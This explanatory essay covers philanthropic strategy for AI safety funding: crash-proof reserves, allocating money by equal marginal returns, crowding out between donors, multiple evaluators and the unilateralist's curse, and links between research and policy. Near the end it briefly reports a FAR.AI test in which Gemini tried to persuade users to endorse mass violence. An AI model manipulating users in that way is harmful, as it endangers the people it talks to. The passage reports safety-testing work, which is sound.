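A group that spends $4 million on staff in 2026 might plan to spend $6 million in 2027 and $8 million in 2028. Suppose AI shares crash at the end of 2027 and every donor whose wealth depends on them stops giving for a year. The table shows how long the group could keep paying its staff under different arrangements.

| How the group is funded | Money for 2028 | Months of payroll |
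|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants from donors with AI wealth | $0 | 0 |
| The same, with $2M saved in 2026 | $2M | 3 |
| The same, with savings that grow to $4M by 2028 | $4M | 6 |
| Half of its income from donors without AI wealth | $4M | 6 |
| Half from such donors, and $4M in savings | $8M | 12 |
| One $18M grant for all three years, paid at the start | $8M | 12 |

The $2 million covered six months of payroll when the group saved it, but the group has since grown, and the same money now covers only three. That isn't enough to get through an SFF main round, which takes about five months. To keep half a year of payroll in reserve, the group has to save another $2 million while hiring. That money could otherwise pay about seven researchers for a year at $300,000 each. Some funders may also take a large bank balance to mean that a group doesn't need their help, so funders should say in advance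 how large a reserve they are happy for a group to hold.

A multi-year grant gives the best protection until it runs out. Redwood Research and Kairos both have two-year grants from 2026, so they will probably seek renewals in 2028, and the two-year period Chen asked about ends in October of that year. A funder can prevent a sudden loss of funding by renewing early. If it adds a third year when the first one ends, the group always has at least one year of support ahead of it and time to shrink gradually if the funder stops.

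A promise of future payments is only as safe as the assets behind it. A funder that commits $18 million but keeps the money in AI shares may be unable to pay the last $8 million after a crash. FTX's grantees also lost promised funding, though those promises were of a different kind. To reduce this risk, the funder could pay the whole sum at the start, or move it into cash or short-term bonds when it approves the grant.

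Having many donors protects a group less if their fortunes fall together. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expects midsize donors to become much more important to animal advocacy. If one of these donors loses interest, the others can keep a group going. But if 20 of them work at Anthropic, a fall in its share price will hit all 20. Public grants are less exposed to share prices, though Anthropic and OpenAI also help fund Britain's Alignment Project.

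A group can also grow in ways that are easier to reverse. If it spends $2 million of its $8 million budget for 2028 on computing instead of salaries, it can cut that spending after a crash without dismissing anyone. A $4 million reserve would then pay its staff for eight months instead of six.

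## How to divide money among areas with different constraints

A funder with a fixed budget for the year does the most good by dividing it so that the last dollar does the same amount of good in every area, however much the average good per dollar differs between areas. If the next dollar would do more good in information security than in interpretability, the funder should move money from interpretability to security until the last dollar does equal good in both.

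### An example with two areas

In the logarithmic model, the good done by the next dollar is an area's weight, k, divided by its current spending. Suppose area A has a weight of 5 and receives $500 million a year, while area B has a weight of 0.5 and receives $20 million. Another $1 million does 5/500 = 0.010 units of good in A and 0.5/20 = 0.025 units in B. The next dollar therefore does 2.5 times as much good in B, even though B has a tenth of A's weight.

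Returns are equal when A receives ten times as much as B, which divides the $520 million into about $473 million for A and $47 million for B. Moving $27 million from A to B would do as much good as giving A an extra $15 million.

Few funders would take $27 million away from groups that have already hired people, so the rule matters mostly for new money. The first $30 million of it should all go to B, bringing B's budget to $50 million. After that, A should get ten of every eleven new dollars, so giving mainly to the neglected area is good advice only for the first $30 million.

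Donors can also use the rule to work out what weights current spending implies. In 2026 advocacy has about $100 million and the rest of the field about $1.5 billion, which is the right division for a donor who gives advocacy a fifteenth of the weight of everything else. A donor who would give it a tenth should want advocacy to get another $50 million before the rest gets any more, while one who would give it a thirtieth should want new money to go to the rest of the field until that reaches $3 billion.

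### When an area can't use more money

Now suppose B is short of people and can use only $30 million a year. The table compares several ways of dividing the same $520 million. For each one, the last column gives the amount of extra money for A that would do as much good as switching from the original division.

| Division | A | B | Next $1M in A | Next $1M in B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $500M | $20M | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | – |
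| Best division with no limit on B | $473M | $47M | 0.0106 | 0.0106 | $15.2M |
| Best division if B can use $30M | $490M | $30M | 0.0102 | 0 (0.0167 if B had the people) | $10.3M |
| Best division if B can use $40M | $480M | $40M | 0.0104 | 0 (0.0125 if B had the people) | $14.5M |

With the $30 million limit, B should get $30 million and A the other $490 million. Another dollar for B would do 1.6 times as much good as one for A if B had someone to hire, but for now it would go unspent or raise salaries. So an area can be both neglected and saturated, and a donor who looks only at its small budget will give it too much.

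Without the limit, funders could achieve the same total with $4.5 million less each year, so they should be willing to spend up to that much annually to remove it. Raising the limit from $30 million to $40 million would bring 85 percent of the benefit of removing it.

The limit on B does more harm as the field grows. If the total budget doubles and B is still limited to $30 million, a dollar that B could use would do 3.4 times as much good as a dollar in A.

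### Ways to raise the limit

Funders can look for founders themselves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time looking for them. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career guide 80,000 Hours, describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. In another case, Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a leading AI company. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving thinks the grant would probably not have happened if the funder had been slower, because both researchers had other offers.

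An existing organisation can sometimes expand into an area more easily than a new one can start. While Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving, he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute had already considered this, and Hazell's advice and grant persuaded it to go ahead.

Small early grants can help build an area that barely exists. Coefficient Giving's chief executive gives the example of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing in American cities. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics believed that zoning rules raised housing costs, but almost nobody was organising to change them. A few small grants to campaign groups and to the movement's first conference made Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. This is the funder's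 own account of a success. Several areas of AI safety are in a similar position, in that many experts think the work is important but few people are doing it.

Prizes let a funder pay for results without knowing in advance who can produce them, which helps when capable people are outside its network. But entrants risk working without being paid. If 20 equally good researchers compete for $100,000, each wins $5,000 on average, which covers a little over four working days at a salary of $300,000 a year. A prize will therefore attract people who already have an income or who wanted to do the work anyway.

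Sometimes the limit is lower than it needs to be because funders haven't looked hard enough for projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending on technical safety. He added that his team had tried to find out what it was missing and was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. The technical team's giving nevertheless more than tripled in 2025. Either many more good projects appeared within a year, or the team found projects its earlier search had missed and created others.

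### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder can also set aside money for a neglected topic and invite proposals, hoping to draw researchers into it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money this takes at the NIH. Most NIH applicants choose their own subjects, but the agency also issues targeted calls, partly to fill gaps in the research it supports. Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, said one purpose of these calls was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

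Myers paired about 140,000 scientists with the funding calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. Software measured how similar each scientist's past publications were to the aims of the call, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money on offer and the number of competitors a scientist could expect.

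The similarity of scientists' work to the topic affected their chance of applying far more than money did. In one version of the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while the same relative increase in money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. Most of the effect of similarity came from scientists whose work was already very close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

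The 2018 draft's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a modest move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. It would take roughly four times as much funding to make the virologist as willing to do the second project as the first.

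Targeted calls can still be worth the cost. The draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal, but the published version concludes that targeted calls may draw scientists who are more productive, which could more than make up for the extra cost. Scientists may not stay with the new topic, however. The American Council on Science and Health, which writes about science for the public, says in its summary of a draft that many went back to their old interests when the award ended.

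AI safety researchers can probably change subjects for less money than biomedical scientists can. A biomedical lab may own single machines that cost more than $100,000 and are useless for another topic, while an AI researcher can run different experiments on the same computers. Myers also studied calls for proposals that staff often wrote to fill gaps. If scientists had avoided those topics for a reason, the estimate overstates the cost of moving to an ordinary topic. This possible overstatement matters less here, because funders of AI safety would also be using calls to fill gaps.

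Even if the true cost is half as large, a funder should look first for people whose work is already close to the neglected topic. To get more research on how a government could misuse AI to hold on to power, it would do better to approach constitutional lawyers than to offer interpretability researchers more money. It should also promise several years of support, since researchers may go back to their old work when a one-year grant ends. Beginners have less to give up, so there is a case for including neglected subjects in training programs before people specialise.

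### When one gift displaces another

So far the example has treated all donors as a single funder. With several funders, a donor also has to consider how the others will respond.

Suppose a research group needs $10 million and a large funder intends to cover whatever other donors don't. If another donor gives the group $1 million, the group still ends up with $10 million, and the large funder has $1 million left for something else. The donor has in effect paid for the large funder's next-best grant. If the large funder has too few grantmakers to place that money, the gift may achieve nothing for a year.

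| How the large funder behaves | Change in the group's budget after a $1M gift | Change in the large funder's money for other grants |
|---|---|---|
| It fills whatever gap remains | None | $1M more |
| It can't or won't support the group | $1M more | None |
| The group lets it provide at most half the budget | $2M more | $1M less |

The last row shows informal matching. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. Counting both dollars as pure gain would overstate the benefit, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar elsewhere. Suppose a dollar in Good Ventures' next-best grant has a value of 1. If money does twice as much good at the grantee, the two dollars are worth 4 and the lost grant 1, so the donor's dollar has a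 net value of 3. If money does equal good in both places, the net value is 1 and the match adds nothing.

### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It was seeking donors to advise and didn't publish the calculation, but it gave four reasons for the difference.

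Some good opportunities were outside Good Ventures' scope, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Many policy groups also needed donors who suited their political setting, so a European group gained more from recognisably European money. Other funders could also correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety work was becoming, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of it. It also thought the field had too little money. It estimated that climate philanthropy totalled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

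The argument about the total has weakened most. If climate giving has stayed the same, it is now only six to ten times as large as the $1.5 billion for AI safety. The comparison was never strong evidence, because it doesn't show how much money either field could use well.

Outside money's advantage of two to five times may have shrunk too. Coefficient Giving's AI giving grew about 2.4-fold from 2025 to 2026, using the $409 million total for 2025. Everyone else's grew 3.2-fold, from $157 million to about $500 million on the cautious estimate. If the two pools pay for different things and each has logarithmic returns, the range falls to between 1.5 and 3.8. Adding the funders missing from the 2025 total would leave the range close to two to five. So outside money probably still does more good than another dollar from Good Ventures, though by less than one might expect after Good Ventures expanded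 its giving so much.

Growth in funding hasn't weakened the reasons for giving that depend on who the donor is. Good Ventures won't support a group outside its scope however much it spends, and the larger Coefficient Giving gets, the harder it is for a grantee to keep Coefficient Giving's share of its funding below half. In May 2026, Muehlhauser still said that money from other sources was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's own.

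### What small donors can do better

A small donor usually knows less than a large funder, so competing with it for the same grants makes little sense. The donor's advantage is in grants that the large funder can't make, won't make or would make too late.

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) lists many areas that large funders can't easily support. Unhobbled donors are willing to give quickly, take risks and do without a tax deduction. Individuals can give directly to political campaigns, where the law limits each donor to $7,000 per candidate, so a hundred people can give a candidate up to $700,000, far more than one billionaire can. Someone with no ties to an AI company can support a group such as METR, which, according to the post, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Small donors can also pay for a project's first few months while a large funder decides, which might take three to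 six months.

An early gift can influence where much larger sums go. If new funders begin by choosing among existing organisations, a $50,000 gift that keeps a promising one running until then could lead to a $5 million grant. The post's author thinks such early donors could have orders of magnitude more impact than large grantmakers, but is less confident about the size of the difference. Most seed gifts won't lead to a grant like that, so a donor should count only how much the gift raises the chance of one. If that increase is 2 percentage points and the new funder's money would otherwise do half as much good, the $50,000 gift gains the equivalent of another $50,000.

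The main danger in funding a project that a large funder turned down is that the funder may have had a good reason. 80,000 Hours calls this adverse selection. Suppose a large funder has declined 100 projects, 50 because it lacked time or they fell outside its scope, and 50 because it found a serious problem. A small donor who can't tell which are which will pick a bad project half the time. If the good ones do three times as much good as an ordinary grant and the bad ones do none, the donor's picks will do an average of 1.5 times as much good as an ordinary grant.

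Funders could reduce this danger by telling others why they declined to fund a project. One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of its reasons applied to each organisation with a funding gap. *We need unhobbled donors* calls for large funders to state their limits publicly. It also proposes a rebate, in which a large funder that expands a project repays its early supporters. Those supporters could then use the money to start something else, much as SFF refills its Speculators' budgets.

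Donors in global health have met the same problem. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* is a discussion about where other people should give after a huge gift to that charity evaluator. One contributor favoured a program that helps start new charities, and attributed this partly to being "cripplingly contrarian". The contributor thought it unclear where a small gift does most good, since nobody yet knew how GiveWell would behave with so much money.

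### Comparing the advice to donors and workers

People who want to help are getting advice that seems contradictory. Each recommendation makes sense under a different assumption about what is scarce.

| Advice | What has to be true | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Give to neglected areas | The area has high weight for its budget and people who can use the money | Other donors close the gap |
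| Give through several independent evaluators | Evaluators make different mistakes | They share the same training, friends and views |
| Become a grantmaker | Good projects, or possible founders, are waiting for someone to find them | Colleagues would have found them anyway |
| Do research or start an organisation | Able people are scarcer than money | Nobody has time to assess or supervise newcomers |
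| Save | The donation grows faster than the field's spending and will still be useful later | AI advances too quickly |

The 2026 post *stop donating to AI safety research*, which urged gifts to lobbying groups, is the clearest example of the advice to fund neglected areas. It argued that only individual donors were free of both the legal and the reputational obstacles. Such advice can go out of date quickly. Public First Action, one of the five groups the post recommended, has since raised so much money that the same reasoning would now lead a donor to choose a different recipient.

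Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for having several evaluators. He thinks the best test of concentration is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the present one stopped funding it. For many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, no one else could, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He advises donors and runs a small fund, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly.

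Having more funders creates a danger called the unilateralist's curse. If any one funder can pay for a project alone, the most optimistic funder decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose each funder has a 60 percent chance of approving a good project and a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful one, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
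| One funder decides | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of five can fund it | 99% | 41% |
| At least two of five must approve | 91% | 8% |

Requiring a second approval gives better results than a single funder on both counts. This supports Lewars, who answers the objection by saying that a handful of funders should compare notes. But he acknowledges that new funders might hire from one small pool of people with similar views. If all five made the same mistakes, the table's last row would be no better than its first. New funders may also poach experienced staff from Coefficient Giving, which would give the field more independence but slow down grants for a while.

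Lewars doubts that any large funder can more than double its grants in a year. If Lewars is right, giving all the new money to existing large funders would leave much of it unspent. Coefficient Giving's AI program has just grown faster than this limit, but the argument for a variety of funders doesn't depend on the forecast, because faster growth by one funder concentrates funding further.

In a guide, 80,000 Hours recommends becoming a grantmaker and expects the field to need dozens more even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and used to employ the guide's author. Others prefer direct work. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had worked a little on starting organisations, thought it usually more effective to found one than to get other people to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and the best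 candidates are often busy with something equally good. A grantmaker who helps start four organisations in a year, one of which would not otherwise have existed, has added one organisation, the same as a founder. But the grantmaker can try again the next year, while the founder will be busy for several years.

The equal-returns rule applies to people as well as to money. If the next grantmaker would do more good than the next researcher, some researchers should become grantmakers, but only until the next person would do equal good in either role. Someone who has already built a good research team should usually stay with it, while someone who knows many capable people and enjoys judging plans may do more good as a grantmaker. The advice to save applies mainly to donors whose assets are likely to grow quickly, for the same reasons that determine when to give.

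### When funders disagree about the weights

The rule is much less helpful when people disagree about what an area is worth. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, written by a funder who mostly gives grants below $50,000, says the field has invested far too much in testing models for dangerous behaviour. It also says most interpretability research is harmful to fund, because the research may help companies build more powerful models before it helps anyone control them. Many other funders support both kinds of work generously, so no formula can find a division that all of them would accept.

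Disagreement between donors can also distort the result. In the example of areas A and B, without the limit, two donors might have $260 million each. One gives B a weight of 0.5 and wants it to have $47 million, while the other gives it a weight of 0.05 and wants it to have $5 million. The sceptic will give B nothing but can't stop the enthusiast from giving the full $47 million, which is what B would get if the enthusiast controlled the entire budget.

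If the two donors instead used the average of their weights, B would get about $27 million. The enthusiast would lose a little and the sceptic would gain more, so the sceptic could compensate the enthusiast, for example by funding another project the enthusiast likes. This works only if each donor thinks the other is reasoning in good faith. A deal is harder to reach when one of them believes that B does damage, because that donor would think giving B $27 million was worse than giving it nothing.

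### When areas depend on one another

The example also assumed that money in A does the same good whatever happens in B. This is often false for research and policy. For instance, *stop donating to AI safety research* argues that technical safety research matters only if AI companies use it, and that without laws they may ignore it when it slows them down or costs too much.

In an extreme case, every $10 million of research needs $1 million of policy work to put its results into practice. With $500 million for research and $20 million for policy, only $200 million of the research gets used. More research then achieves nothing, while each additional $1 million for policy brings another $10 million of research into use. Once policy funding reaches $50 million, adding money to either area alone achieves nothing, so funders have to increase both together. If they judged each area separately,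 they would conclude that neither should get more.

Companies sometimes act on safety research without a law requiring them to. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

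Policy can also depend on research. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on advanced models, but according to Founders Pledge it lacked the capacity to test for manipulation. The fund therefore gave FAR.AI $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to develop and run these tests. It also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, to help defend the country's AI Security Institute from political threats, reasoning that tests are useless if governments dismantle the institutions that use them.

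These grants show how a donor can look for a missing step in a chain of work instead of the area with the smallest budget. Even then, a grant may only replace money that would have come from elsewhere. FAR.AI already had more than $30 million from larger funders and might have paid for the European tests itself. Founders Pledge's $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results seems less likely to have replaced someone else's money.
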